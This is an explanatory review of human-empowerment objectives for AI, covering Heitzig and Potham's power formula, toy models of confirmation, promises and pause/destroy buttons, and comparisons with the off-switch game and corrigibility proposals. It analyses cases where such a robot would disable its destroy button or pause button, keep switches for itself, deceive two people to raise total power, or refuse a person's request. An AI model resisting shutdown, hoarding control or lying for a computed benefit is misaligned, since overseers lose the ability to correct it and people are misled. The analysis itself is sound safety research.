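Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot would avoid overwhelming people, but a person with 19 options would still choose wrongly nearly half the time. Making the person more careful (raising β) doesn't help much, because the robot adds options until the success rate falls back close to half. The success rate depends mainly on ζ. With ζ = 4, the robot would offer this person six options, and they would choose correctly 80% of the time. The formula gives a good reason to limit options, but 19 looks like too many for anyone who minds getting the wrong thing.

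### One person's last choice

Present aggregate power combines the individual power of everyone the robot considers:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

Each person's term in the sum shrinks as their power grows, so the people with the least power matter most. The parameter ξ > 0 sets how strongly the robot favours them.

The axioms again include delay invariance, along with anonymity, under which it doesn't matter which person has how much power, and disempowerment focus, under which adding a person with unlimited power doesn't change the total. The designer also needs one of two fairness conditions, either of which is enough to give the formula its form. Inequality aversion requires the total to rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their positions. Limited trade-off requires that some losses to one person be too large for any gain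 to an equally powerful person to offset.

With ξ = 3, a person with 1 bit adds 2⁻³, or one eighth, to the sum. Eight such people bring it to exactly 1, and P is zero. Now suppose the robot takes away one person's last bit. That person alone adds 1, and the other seven still add something however powerful they become, so the sum is above 1 and P is negative. No gain to the seven can make up for the loss. More generally, a person's last bit is safe from any gains to k others who start with 1 bit each if

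$$k\le 2^{\xi}-1$$

The protection ends abruptly at eight others, where the sum starts at nine eighths. The robot can then improve its score by taking one person's last bit if the eight others each end up with more than 2 bits, which five reliable options would give them. Protecting someone against gains to a million others who have 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 20. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1, which protects a person against gains to only one other.

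Partial losses are also easier to justify. With ξ = 3, the robot may take nine tenths of a person's last bit if each of the seven others rises from 1 bit to a little over 1.74 (four reliable options would give them 2). But gains to people who are already well off count for much less. If the others start with 2 bits instead of 1, gains to 56 of them, however large, can't make up for one person losing their last bit.

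The total also depends on how many people the robot counts. Eight people with 1 bit each give a P of zero, while one person with 1 bit gives a P of 3. Someone who dies must stay in the sum with zero bits, because removing them would raise the score. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to face problems of population ethics and of deciding who counts as human when it covers very many people.

### Power over time

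A robot that considered only the present might give people a great deal of power today at the cost of having almost none next year. Long-term power therefore takes in every moment of each possible future:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[W^{\rho}\big],\qquad W=\sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,j}\,2^{-\eta P(s_{t+j})}$$

W is a sum over one possible future, where j counts the steps from the present moment t until that future ends. The expectation averages over possible futures. The robot's discount γ_r, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. If γ_r is 0.99 per step, power a hundred steps away has 37% of the weight of power now. Raising η makes the robot prefer steady power to alternating periods of high and low power. Raising ρ makes it prefer predictable futures to uncertain ones, and setting ρ to 1 simplifies the calculation because the robot can do it one step at a time.

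The axioms for these two steps allow a robot that avoids unevenness and uncertainty, one that ignores them or one that seeks them out. Heitzig and Potham chose the first kind because they wanted the robot to reduce both. They also combine power across people first and then across time, again for pragmatic reasons. This order gives a figure for humanity's power at any one time, suits existing learning methods and is common in the economics of climate change. But it gives two people who take turns at having little power the same score as a pair in which one person is always powerless. The paper gives an alternative formula that adds up each person's power over their lifetime first, which would score these two cases differently.

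Another difficulty is that a future that stops early can score better than one that continues, because every moment adds something to the sum and so lowers L. With η = ρ = 1 and γ_r = 0.99, a hundred steps with a P of 2 give an L of −3.99, while a future that ends at once in a final state with a P of zero gives a higher L of 0. The designer can avoid this by treating a disaster as a state that repeats for the remaining steps, which lowers its L to −5.99. *Goal Revelation* treats interactions that end early in the same way. The axioms do not require this, so a carelessly built model could give the robot a reason to end the interaction early.

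### A soft choice of action

The robot does not always take the action with the highest expected score. It chooses each action a with a probability that depends on that score:

$$\pi_r(a)\propto 2^{\beta_r Q(a)},\qquad Q(a)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\big[2^{-L(s')}\mid a\big]$$

β_r sets how strongly the robot favours better actions. At β_r = 5, an action that is one bit better than the only alternative is 32 times as likely, so the robot chooses it 97% of the time. Heitzig and Potham want this softness because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a robot that pushed the measure to its maximum might drive those aspects to very bad values.

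However, a soft choice sometimes produces bad actions. With a hundred alternatives that are each one bit worse, the same robot would choose one of them about three quarters of the time. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham described a robot that has access to a switch that destroys the world and would have some chance of flipping it. They suggested that the robot assume a low β_r when planning, so that it avoids situations where a slip would be disastrous, and use a higher β_r when acting.

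### What the robot has to be given

These calculations depend on a world model, a set of possible goals and a model of human behaviour. The world model must predict the results of everyone's actions. The theory assumes that the world has a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one, so that the robot can work backwards from the final states. Working backwards is feasible only for small worlds. Designers can also add to the world model a small chance that the robot breaks down, which gives the robot a reason not to make people too dependent on it.

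The goals are meant to cover anything people might want. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive them from large language models, which learn mostly from general data about people, so that the robot needs no information about a particular person's wishes. But the score depends on how the goals are divided up. If the list contains a hundred goals for the colour of a bedroom wall and one for having dinner, the robot can raise the score far more by supplying paint than food. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such a list could be badly specified or manipulated.

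They suggest making every state of the world model a goal, which removes the need for a separate list and makes power easier to compute. This would bring back much of what they criticize in channel capacity, because every setting of the seven useless switches would become a goal and the score would depend on how finely the model describes the world. Another suggestion is to weight the goals by how likely people are to have them, and to update the weights as the robot learns. This would move the robot towards goal inference, and how far would depend on how fast it learns.

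The model of human behaviour has to predict how a person would act for each goal they might have. In one example, people sometimes follow habits or social norms and otherwise choose as Boltzmann-rational agents, guided by what they expect others to do. The parameter β sets how reliably they choose the better option. If β varies with the situation, the robot has a reason to put people in situations where they think more clearly. But knowing β may not be enough to predict what people do, because the same β can be consistent with different behaviour. In one of the 2025 examples, a person can stay in a good state and be rewarded at each step, or leave it for good. With β = 0.2 and a discount of 0.99, somebody who expects to slip up soon sees little value in staying and does so only 63% of the time at each step, while somebody who expects to keep staying almost always stays. Ruling out returns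 to an earlier state avoids this ambiguity, but such returns are common in daily life.

Some of the assumptions about people were chosen for their effect on the robot. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham assumed that people expect the worst action the robot has not ruled out. They said they did this to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not for realism. The assumption is clever, but it makes the robot's estimate of what people can do less trustworthy, and the whole objective depends on that estimate.

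The paper warns of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. In the menu example, a robot that believed β was 4 when it was really 3 would offer 54 options and expect the person to choose correctly 51% of the time, but the person would do so only 27% of the time. This kind of error is hard to notice from the robot's own scores, which would look better than before. The paper calls for independent teams to look for such failures in the whole system, including how it learns its models. *Goal Revelation* mentions a companion manuscript about how an objective like this could game the choice of its own goals.

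### A key and a locked door

The 2025 paper tested the objective in a small grid. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a person would pursue each goal, then learned its own policy, with human power as its only reward. The objective was the one described above with ρ set to 1, apart from some details of how it counts goals.

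| Parameter | Effect of raising it | Value in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| γ_h | Goals that take longer to reach count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ | Unreliable goals count for less | 2 |
| ξ | The least powerful people count for more | 1 |
| η | The robot prefers steadier power over time | 1.1 |
| γ_r | Power in the distant future counts for more | 0.99 |
| β_r | The robot chooses the best action more often | 5 |

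In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, so it can learn a useful series of steps without being told the person's goal. The grid experiment was a very limited test of the theory because it involved only one person. It did not test how the robot would divide power between people, which is the main thing the fairness axioms add. It also did not compare the robot with one that maximised the person's empowerment, which would probably have opened the door too, since that gives the person more squares to reach. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves larger tests to a companion paper.

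## Orders, pauses and shutdown under a human-power objective

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* argues that a robot built to maximise human power would take orders and accept correction as a result of that objective, so designers would not have to add separate rules for these. The argument rests on a few toy models, not on the key-and-door grid, where nobody gave the robot orders or tried to switch it off. In these models, the robot obeys after checking, says in advance what it will do and usually lets people pause it, but it usually stops them from destroying it.

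### How many times to ask

In the confirmation model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. The robot chooses a number k and binds itself to act once the person has given an order and confirmed it k − 1 times. Each time, the person has a probability ε of choosing wrongly. If they fail to confirm, the process starts again. Their capability for the task they want is

$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\big)}$$

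The numerator is the discounted probability of getting every answer right in the first round, and the denominator allows for further rounds. With a discount of 0.99 per step and an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Orders needed, including confirmations | Chance of getting the wrong task | Average steps before the robot acts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
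| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 4.1 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.02% | 6.1 | 0.941 |

The robot therefore asks for confirmation once. A third order would catch a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh the benefit. Heitzig and Potham (2025) got three orders from the same numbers because they did not discount the first round. The number of orders needed does not always rise with the error rate. The same formula gives one order at an error rate of 1%, three at 20%, and one again at 50%, where a confirmation provides no information about what the person wants.

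The model treats mistakes as independent. But someone who has misunderstood what task A involves will confirm it every time, so asking them repeatedly would not help.

According to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a robot that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask for confirmation, because that measure ignores human error. This depends on how the designer models the error. If the calculation treated slips as noise between the person's intention and the robot's response, as with the faulty lever, confirmation would raise empowerment too.

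A more serious limitation is that the robot in this model cares only about the person's power at the moment when it chooses k. If the task can't be undone, the person loses the choice once the robot acts, so a robot that cares about later power has a reason to delay acting. Heitzig and Potham note that such a robot would ask more often, but they don't calculate how much more. If it uses a discount factor of 0.99, the outcome is permanent, ζ is 2, and ξ and η are 1, a person who never makes mistakes would have to give the order more than a dozen times. The robot eventually obeys only because the model makes the robot's promise binding.

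### Why a promise can add to a person's power

The robot also has a reason to make promises. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and binds itself to follow them, a person who never errs can get either task, which is 1 bit of power. If it does A regardless of the buttons, the person has 0 bits. If it secretly plans to follow the buttons but leaves them unlabelled, the person can only guess which one to press. Each goal then has a 50% chance, and with ζ = 2 the person's power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit, which is lower than if the robot had ignored the buttons.

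The paper proves a general version for one perfectly rational person. In the proof, the robot works out the best policy it could follow without making any promise, then commits to it. Its behaviour stays the same, so whatever the person would have done before still works equally well. But the person now knows what the robot will do and may find a better plan, so their capability can't fall and will usually rise.

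The proof assumes that the robot can explain its whole policy, which the paper acknowledges will usually be impossible. As an approximation, the paper suggests grouping similar goals and giving each group a labelled button, but it does not test this.

The result gives people limited control for two reasons. The robot binds itself to the highest-scoring policy, which may disable its off switch, and people can know the policy without being able to change it. The robot may also withhold a choice from someone it considers unreliable. In the button example, a person with an error rate of ε has log₂(2(1 − ε)²) bits of power, which is negative once ε exceeds about 29%. Above that rate, the robot scores better by choosing the task itself.

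### Keeping one button and disabling the other

The shutdown model has a pause button and a destroy button, and the person can reverse a pause but not destruction. The robot decides which buttons work. The person can attain y goals with the robot's help and x without it. A working button adds to the person's power because they can choose whether to use it. If the buttons work, then at each step the person has the robot paused with probability p and destroys it with probability q.

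The published proof gives x and y in bits, but its formula is correct only if they are numbers of goals, as the 2025 paper defined them. The proof also counts each button as adding one goal. By the paper's own rule for combining independent choices, a working button should double the number of goals, since the person can combine either setting with anything else they want. The table gives the expected W, the discounted sum that the robot tries to keep low, calculated both ways. It assumes y = 100, x = 90, γ_r = 0.99, ξ = η = 1 and p = q = 1%.

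| Working buttons | W if each button adds one goal | W if each button doubles the goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pause only | 0.991 | 0.501 |
| Pause and destroy | 1.046 | 0.679 |

In both versions, the robot keeps only the pause button working. A pause briefly takes away a little of the person's help, while destruction ends that help permanently. With a 1% chance of destruction per step, about half of the discounted future would come after it. If this chance, q, falls to 0.05%, keeping both buttons working gives the lowest W in either version (0.988 and 0.291). The robot therefore leaves the destroy button working only when it is almost certain that people won't press it.

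It blocks pausing as well if people pause it often or depend on it heavily. In the published version, with the numbers above, this happens when p exceeds about 9%. If each button doubles the goals, the robot blocks pausing when

$$\frac{y}{x}>1+\frac{1}{\gamma_r\,p}$$

With p at 10%, the robot disables the button if it multiplies the person's goals by more than about 11. With p at 50%, a factor of about three is enough. The more useful the robot is, the less often people can pause it before it disables the button, which is the opposite of what anyone worried about very capable systems would want.

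The conclusion that the robot will allow pausing "for most parameter combinations" comes from approximations and a numerical map for one pair of values of x and y. It summarizes that map reasonably well, but how often a real robot would allow pausing depends on how much help the robot gives.

### Shutdown as evidence, and shutdown as a command

In the button model, the person presses at random. A press tells the robot nothing about whether it is doing harm, although that is the main reason anyone would want the button. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, built their model around this information. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that the person can switch it off. Its incentive to wait is

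$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

where U is the action's value to the person and π(U) is the probability that they allow it.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 8 if they always judge correctly, because they stop the action when it is bad. If the person errs at a fixed rate, waiting is better as long as that rate is below one in three. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, any chance of human error gives it a reason to bypass the off switch.

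Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot defers when it is uncertain about what the person wants and the person is fairly good at choosing it. They accept that the second condition can fail. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) showed that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that when the person is boundedly rational, the robot must be uncertain for it not to disable its off switch.

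The two approaches fail in different circumstances. In the off-switch game, the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more certain of what people want, even if it is wrong. The human-power robot forms no beliefs about what people currently want, so such certainty cannot weaken its reason to keep the pause button, but that reason does weaken as people come to depend on the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if the person's choice is unrelated to U, their robot never does better by waiting than by choosing for itself. The human-power robot tolerates random pausing, but only because its objective counts the button as an option.

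A third approach makes accepting correction the goal, a property AI safety researchers call corrigibility. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose training a model whose only overriding aim is to empower a designated person or group, the principal, to guide, correct and shut it down. The model may protect itself so that the principal keeps a working tool, but a shutdown command immediately overrides this. In the papers on human power, which Potham also co-wrote, shutdown is instead one option among many, and the robot can trade it for others.

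Potham and Harms give examples that show how preserving a principal's control differs from maximising everybody's power. In one, a principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in a pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms count this as a failure because the agent pursued something other than the principal's control. A robot that maximised everybody's power would probably favour the donation. Potham and Harms also count it as a failure if an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

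That second example shows the danger of making one party's control the only goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) warns that people could use corrigibility to redirect an AI from broadly beneficial goals to private ones. Potham and Harms call for audits, legal liability and some technical limits that apply whatever the principal orders, but the technical limits would be exceptions to the single goal. Their proposal is also a research plan, with no experiments yet showing that a model trained this way stays corrigible.

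*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* briefly suggests having the robot serve its principal without letting aggregate human power fall in the long run. This constraint would protect other people from a harmful principal. But shutting down a useful robot also lowers human power, so the constraint could forbid the robot to obey a shutdown order unless the designer explicitly exempted shutdown.

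### More switches for the robot and false beliefs for people

The objective doesn't limit the robot's own power. In the 2025 paper's example, the robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, each controlling some aspect of the world. Fewer than half of the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot gives the person the readable ones and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches, four of them readable, then after five boxes the person has 20 and the robot has 30.

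The robot leaves its own switches alone because it doesn't know how the person would want them set, but it flips them if it has to in order to open the next box. According to the paper, it is debatable whether this matters as long as people's power grows too. It would matter if the robot's model of people were wrong, because the robot would then have most of the means to act on that error.

The objective can also reward deception. In another 2025 example, two rational people each have one goal and must either cooperate or defect.

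| Choices | First person's chance of success | Second person's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Two people each do best by cooperating if the other defects, and by defecting if the other cooperates. If both predict correctly, one defects and the other cooperates. But if the robot convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, this raises aggregate power from −3.32 to −1.83 bits, so the robot prefers to lie. Heitzig and Potham say the better total might justify the lie. The person who would have defected successfully might disagree, and the model gives the robot no honest alternative, such as helping the two make a binding agreement.

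Another example is a robot that could give somebody a pill that causes a permanent coma. For a person with 100 attainable goals and a robot discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Many people would approve of the refusal, but it comes from the same calculation that leads the robot to disable the destroy button. A request from the person would not by itself change the robot's decision.

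The 2025 paper works through these three cases as toy examples. The 2026 paper lists the same behaviours as hypotheses but does not formally analyse them under its revised objective. To address deception, it proposes penalising the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts they will do. In the example above, the penalty would have to outweigh a gain of about 1.5 bits. The penalty would not cover lies about the robot itself, and the authors have not analysed it.

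### A robot that expects to fail

An appendix to *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* says designers can add a risk of breakdown to the world model to keep people from depending on the robot. It does not analyse the effects, but an invented example shows how the change could work. A robot can do everything for a person, who then has 100 goals while it works and 10 after it breaks down. Or it can spend time teaching the person, who then has 50 goals while it works and 40 afterwards. The robot chooses the option with the lower W. With a discount of 0.99 and no breakdowns, W is 1 for doing everything and 2 for teaching, so the robot does everything. With a 2% chance per step of permanent breakdown, W is 7.0 for doing everything and 2.3 for teaching, so it teaches. Teaching should also make the robot more likely to accept being paused, because the person loses less without the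 robot.

The appendix also proposes that the robot account for a small chance that it will become permanently corrupted, after which it would try to minimise human power. The calculation reverses the sign of human power while the robot is corrupted, and the sign of the long-term score L wherever the robot passes from healthy to corrupted.

As written, this seems to give the robot a reason to welcome corruption. L falls as the future gets longer, and reversing its sign turns that penalty into a bonus. With γ_r at 0.99, a healthy robot that permanently keeps a person at 100 goals gets an L of 0, while a corrupted one that permanently leaves them a single goal gets 6.64 after the reversal. Averaging over time instead of summing would remove the problem.

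With that correction, the idea could reverse the result about the destroy button. Suppose the robot has a 0.1% chance per step of becoming corrupted and leaving the person with one goal. The person destroys a corrupted robot one step after the corruption, but also has a 1% chance per step of destroying a healthy one by mistake. If the person has 100 goals with a healthy robot and 90 without it, W is about nine times as high when the button is disabled as when it works. The robot would keep the button working if it predicted that the person would notice the corruption and still be able to act.

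## How the objectives combine the control of several agents

The robot that disabled its destroy button had an objective that included only people's power. The game companion's objective included both the companion's control and the player's. Other objectives add a bystander's control or treat a team as one agent. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Whose control counts | Channel | How the objective combines the terms | What the assistant must know |
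|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game companion | Player and companion | Each one's actions to their own sensors, and companion's actions to player's sensors | Weighted sum | The game's rules, and what the player can do and sense |
| Robot in place of Asimov's laws | Person and robot | Each one's actions to their own sensors, and person's actions to robot's sensors | Left open | How the surroundings respond, and what the person can do and sense |
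| Lunar Lander copilot | Person | Random simulated actions to final positions, scored by variance | Added to a task reward | The possible actions, and a simulator |
| Learned assistant (ESR) | Person | Person's usual actions to later states | Sum over time | Records of the person's actions and what followed |
| Coding assistant (Empower) | Programmer | Next token to later text, replaced by the token's surprise | Limit on surprise per suggestion | Finished programs, and a language model to score them |
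| Assistant that protects a bystander | User and bystander | Each one's actions to their own later position | Sum with equal weights | What both people can do |
| Cooperating agents | The whole team | Everyone's actions together to the next state | One capacity, added to a task reward | Everyone's actions and observations during training |
| Human-power robot | Every person, but not the robot | None; it uses the chance of reaching each possible goal | Inequality-averse aggregate | The possible goals, and how people would pursue them |

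### Three meanings of joint empowerment

Joint empowerment can mean any single quantity that combines the empowerment of two or more agents. Three versions appear in the table:

- The sum adds up each agent's own channel capacity, with or without weights.
- The combined capacity treats all the agents as one and measures how much their actions together could convey to the next state.
- The inequality-averse aggregate adds up people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have less.

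Van der Heiden and colleagues define the combined capacity for n agents as

$$\mathfrak{E}^{J}(s)=\max_{p(a^1,\dots,a^n)} I(A^1,\dots,A^n;\,S'\mid s)$$

where s is the current state and S′ the next one.

An invented example shows how the three differ. A room has two switches, and everyone can see both. Whoever controls a switch can set it up or down, which gives them 1 bit of control. In the last column, both agents count as people and their bits of control count as individual power, with ξ = 1.

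| Who controls the switches | Sum | Combined capacity | Aggregate, if both agents are people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agent controls both | 2 | 2 | −0.32 |
| Each agent controls one | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The second agent controls both | 2 | 2 | −0.32 |

If one agent is a person and the other a robot, the sum and the combined capacity are both 2 bits no matter who is in control. A robot that maximised either of them would have no reason to give the person control of a switch, or to leave alone a switch that the person already controls.

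The aggregate excludes the robot. With one person and ξ = 1, it equals that person's power, which is 2 bits if they control both switches and zero if the robot does. A plain sum that excluded the robot would give the same values. Inequality aversion matters only when there are at least two people. Giving each of two people one switch yields −log₂(2⁻¹ + 2⁻¹) = 0, while giving one person both yields −log₂(2⁻² + 2⁰) ≈ −0.32, so the robot prefers the even split.

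Individual power in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* depends on goals, so these figures would change with the list of goals. Suppose the goals are the four possible settings of the two switches, ζ is 2, and neither person can predict the other's choice. With one switch each, both people have a 50% chance of getting the setting they want, which gives them 0 bits of power each and an aggregate of −1. If one person controls both switches, they have 2 bits and the other has −2, for an aggregate of −2.09, so the even split still scores higher.

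### Weights and exchange rates

A designer can make the sum favour the person by giving the person's control more weight. The game companion's weights of 0.5 for the player, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion do not achieve this if the player and the companion can both see the switches. The companion then has the same influence over what the player sees as over what it sees itself, so both of the last two weights apply to its control of a switch. They add up to 0.5, the same as the player's weight, so every division of the switches scores exactly 1. In the dungeon game the two characters sensed different things, so this tie would not always occur there.

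Reversing the direction of transfer, as Salge and Polani recommend, breaks the tie. With the same three weights, the person's control of a switch would then have a total weight of 0.8 and the robot's 0.2. The score would be 1.6 if the person controlled both switches, 1 if they controlled one each, and 0.4 if the robot controlled both. The direction of transfer can therefore matter more than a moderate change in the weights.

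Weights also set an exchange rate between one agent's bits and another's. If the transfer term stays the same, the companion will give up 1 bit of the player's empowerment to gain more than 2.5 bits of its own. Because empowerment is logarithmic, losing 1 bit means losing half of one's options. The companion would therefore let the player's options fall from two to one, or from 1,000 to 500, if its own rose from one to six. Most people would presumably mind the drop from two to one much more.

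The weight the aggregate gives to a person's gain depends on how much power they already have. With ξ = 1, a small gain counts four times as much for somebody with no bits as for somebody with 2 bits. This usually leads to equal shares, but *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes an exception for resources that become much more useful in larger amounts. For example, a robot might have two parts of a tool to give out, where one part alone adds 0.1 bits to a person's power and both together add 4. If two people start with no bits and ξ = 1, giving them one part each scores −0.90 and giving both parts to one person scores −0.09. The robot would give both parts to one person unless ξ were about 10 or more.

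### A strict order of priorities

Guckelsberger and colleagues suggested a strict order as an alternative to weights, in which the terms below the player's empowerment only break ties. A year later, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* argued against such a ranking, although it was criticising the hierarchy in Asimov's laws. Two actions will almost always differ slightly in their effect on human empowerment, so ties would be rare and the robot would in effect maximise human empowerment alone. For example, a robot following a strict order would wreck itself to leave a person with 3.001 bits of empowerment instead of 3.

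Salge and Polani illustrate the problem with a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on Earth, all of them peaceful. Asimov's laws, read strictly, require it to let the robots be destroyed. Salge and Polani think some harm to a person must be small enough to accept instead, partly because losing the robots would leave fewer to protect people later.

Their objection is right about small differences, but exact ties are more common than it implies. Their laser simulation, for example, has a flat area far from the person, where a strict order would let the next term decide. If a robot estimated empowerment from random samples, however, sampling errors would break the ties and the lower terms would hardly ever matter.

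As a compromise, the robot could consider only actions within, say, 0.1 bits of the best one for the person, and choose among them by the next term. It would then no longer destroy itself to gain the person a thousandth of a bit. But somebody would have to choose the tolerance, and a robot that gave up 0.1 bits at every step could greatly reduce the person's empowerment within an hour.

### A lamp that two people control

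In the switch example, each switch works whatever the other agent does. Control is harder to divide when both agents act on the same thing. Suppose a lamp lights up when exactly one of two people presses a button (an exclusive-or rule). They decide at the same time whether to press, and each can see only the lamp.

If your partner never presses, your button decides whether the lamp lights up, and you have 1 bit of empowerment. The same is true if your partner always presses, except that your button now keeps the lamp off. If your partner presses at random half the time, the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whatever you do, and you have zero bits. In general, if your partner presses with probability q, your empowerment is

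$$\mathfrak{E}=1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

A partner who presses 10% of the time leaves you with 0.53 bits, the same as the faulty lever that lit the wrong lamp one time in ten, because your partner's unpredictability has the same effect as a fault in the machine.

The combined capacity of the two people is 1 bit in every case, because together they can always turn the lamp on or off. The sum of their individual capacities varies from zero, if both press at random, to 2 bits, if neither ever presses. That maximum is odd because it is twice what a lamp with two states can convey, and it occurs when nobody uses the lamp. The sum counts the control each person would have if they alone started acting.

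Salge and Polani observe that control of a shared variable is a limited resource, so that if one agent has full control of it, the other has none. Effective empowerment makes this precise. If two people choose their actions A₁ and A₂ independently, the information that they actually convey to a shared variable S obeys

$$I(A_1;S)+I(A_2;S)\le H(S)$$

For the lamp, H(S) is at most 1 bit. If you press at random and your partner never presses, you convey the whole bit and your partner conveys none. Channel capacities can add up to more than 1 bit because each is calculated under a different assumption about how the agents act.

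To give a person control of something shared, an assistant should therefore be predictable or not interfere. An assistant whose objective also includes its own control gains when the person is predictable, which is an awkward incentive. It could learn to predict the person better, as in Salge and Polani's shutdown simulation, or it could encourage them to stick to fixed habits.

Empowerment also depends on what people can sense. If you could see your partner's button after you had both pressed, your empowerment would be 1 bit even with a random partner, because the lamp and the button together would show what you had done. You still couldn't turn the lamp on at will, because you would have to press before knowing what your partner did.

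Two people who can talk to each other do not have this difficulty. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions that the aggregate could also include groups, with each group's power measured by the goals its members could reach together. A robot would then get credit for helping the two people agree, but the paper does not develop the idea. It also leaves open how to treat one person's ability to affect another's power.

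### Training a team with social empowerment

Agents that learn together can come to rely on their partners' habits instead of watching what their partners do, and then they fail when a partner changes. Van der Heiden and colleagues tried to prevent this with social empowerment, an extra reward based on either transfer empowerment between agents' actions or the combined capacity of the whole team.

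They chose capacity instead of the influence that agents actually exert on each other. To exert influence, an agent has to keep varying its actions, which could interfere with a good strategy once it has found one. Capacity requires only that the agent's partner would react if the agent acted differently. They introduced the combined capacity mainly to save computation. Transfer empowerment has to be calculated separately in each direction for every pair of agents, which means 6 calculations for three agents and 90 for ten.

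In one task, a speaker sent symbols to guide a listener to one of several landmarks. In another, three agents had to go to three different landmarks without being told which to take. In the third, three cars shared a road. The table compares agents trained by a standard multi-agent method to agents that also received social empowerment.

| Task and measure | Standard method | With social empowerment | Version used |
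|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener: reached the target | 40.5% | 61.1% | Transfer |
| Speaker and listener: hit an obstacle | 49.4% | 31.1% | Transfer |
| Three landmarks: succeeded | 80.5% | 95.9% | Combined |
| Three landmarks: collided | 53.3% | 13.3% | Combined |
| Cars at junctions: collided | 12.7% | 5.6% | Combined |
| Cars among obstacles: collided | 31.9% | 12.4% | Combined |

The speaker and listener results come from a version with six landmarks, five symbols and six obstacles that only the speaker could see. In an easier version with three landmarks and three symbols, the two methods did about equally well (92.0% and 91.1%), so the extra reward helped only when the speaker could not just name the target.

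In the three-landmark task, transfer empowerment reduced collisions only to 43.3%, so the measure that takes less computation also worked better. The likely reason, also given in the paper, is that the combined capacity is low when agents are so close together that they have little room to move. Agents can avoid such positions without taking much account of their partners' decisions, so the result is stronger evidence that the reward keeps agents apart than that it makes them responsive to each other.

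These agents also shared a single task reward, so it did not matter which of them had control. The fact that the combined capacity worked in a team therefore does not justify using it between a person and a robot, where the robot could take both switches without lowering the score. Van der Heiden and colleagues did not test their agents with unfamiliar partners, such as people.

### Treating other agents as interference

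*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a separate score that takes the others into account. It uses the interference channel, a telecommunications model in which several senders each transmit to their own receiver and disturb one another's signals. In this case, each agent's actions are the signal, its own future state is the receiver, and the other agents' actions are noise.

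In the simplest case, with two agents and one action each, the first agent's empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{1}=\tfrac12\log_2\left(1+\frac{g_{11}P_1}{N+g_{12}P_2}\right)$$

P₁ and P₂ are the agents' power budgets, which limit how much their actions can vary. The numbers g₁₁ and g₁₂ are how strongly the first and second agents' actions, respectively, affect the first agent's state, and N is the sensor noise. If the first agent's signal g₁₁P₁ is 3 and N is 1, that agent has 1 bit of empowerment when it is alone and half a bit when the second agent adds interference g₁₂P₂ of 2.

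Real agents can act in many directions over many steps, and the method handles this as follows:

1. It works out how small changes in each agent's actions would change every agent's future state.
2. One agent at a time spreads its power budget over the possible directions, putting more where its actions stand out most clearly from the noise. Engineers call this water-filling.
3. The agents repeat this, each responding to what the others have just done, until none of them changes its allocation. They have then reached a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise its own empowerment by changing its allocation alone.
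4. Each agent takes the action that most increases either its own empowerment, which the paper calls egoistic, or that of another agent, which it calls altruistic.

Shah and colleagues first tried this on two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sense only that pendulum's angle. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the strong one swung upright and stayed there while the tendon held the weak one back. When they were about equally strong, both could get upright together, though each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated. If the right-hand agent was altruistic, the left-hand one got upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

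They then simulated a flock of 125 agents moving at constant speed. Without an empowerment objective, the agents copied their neighbours' direction until they were all heading the same way, and each one's influence over its own direction declined. Egoistic agents instead split into two streams heading in opposite directions, and their average empowerment stayed much higher.

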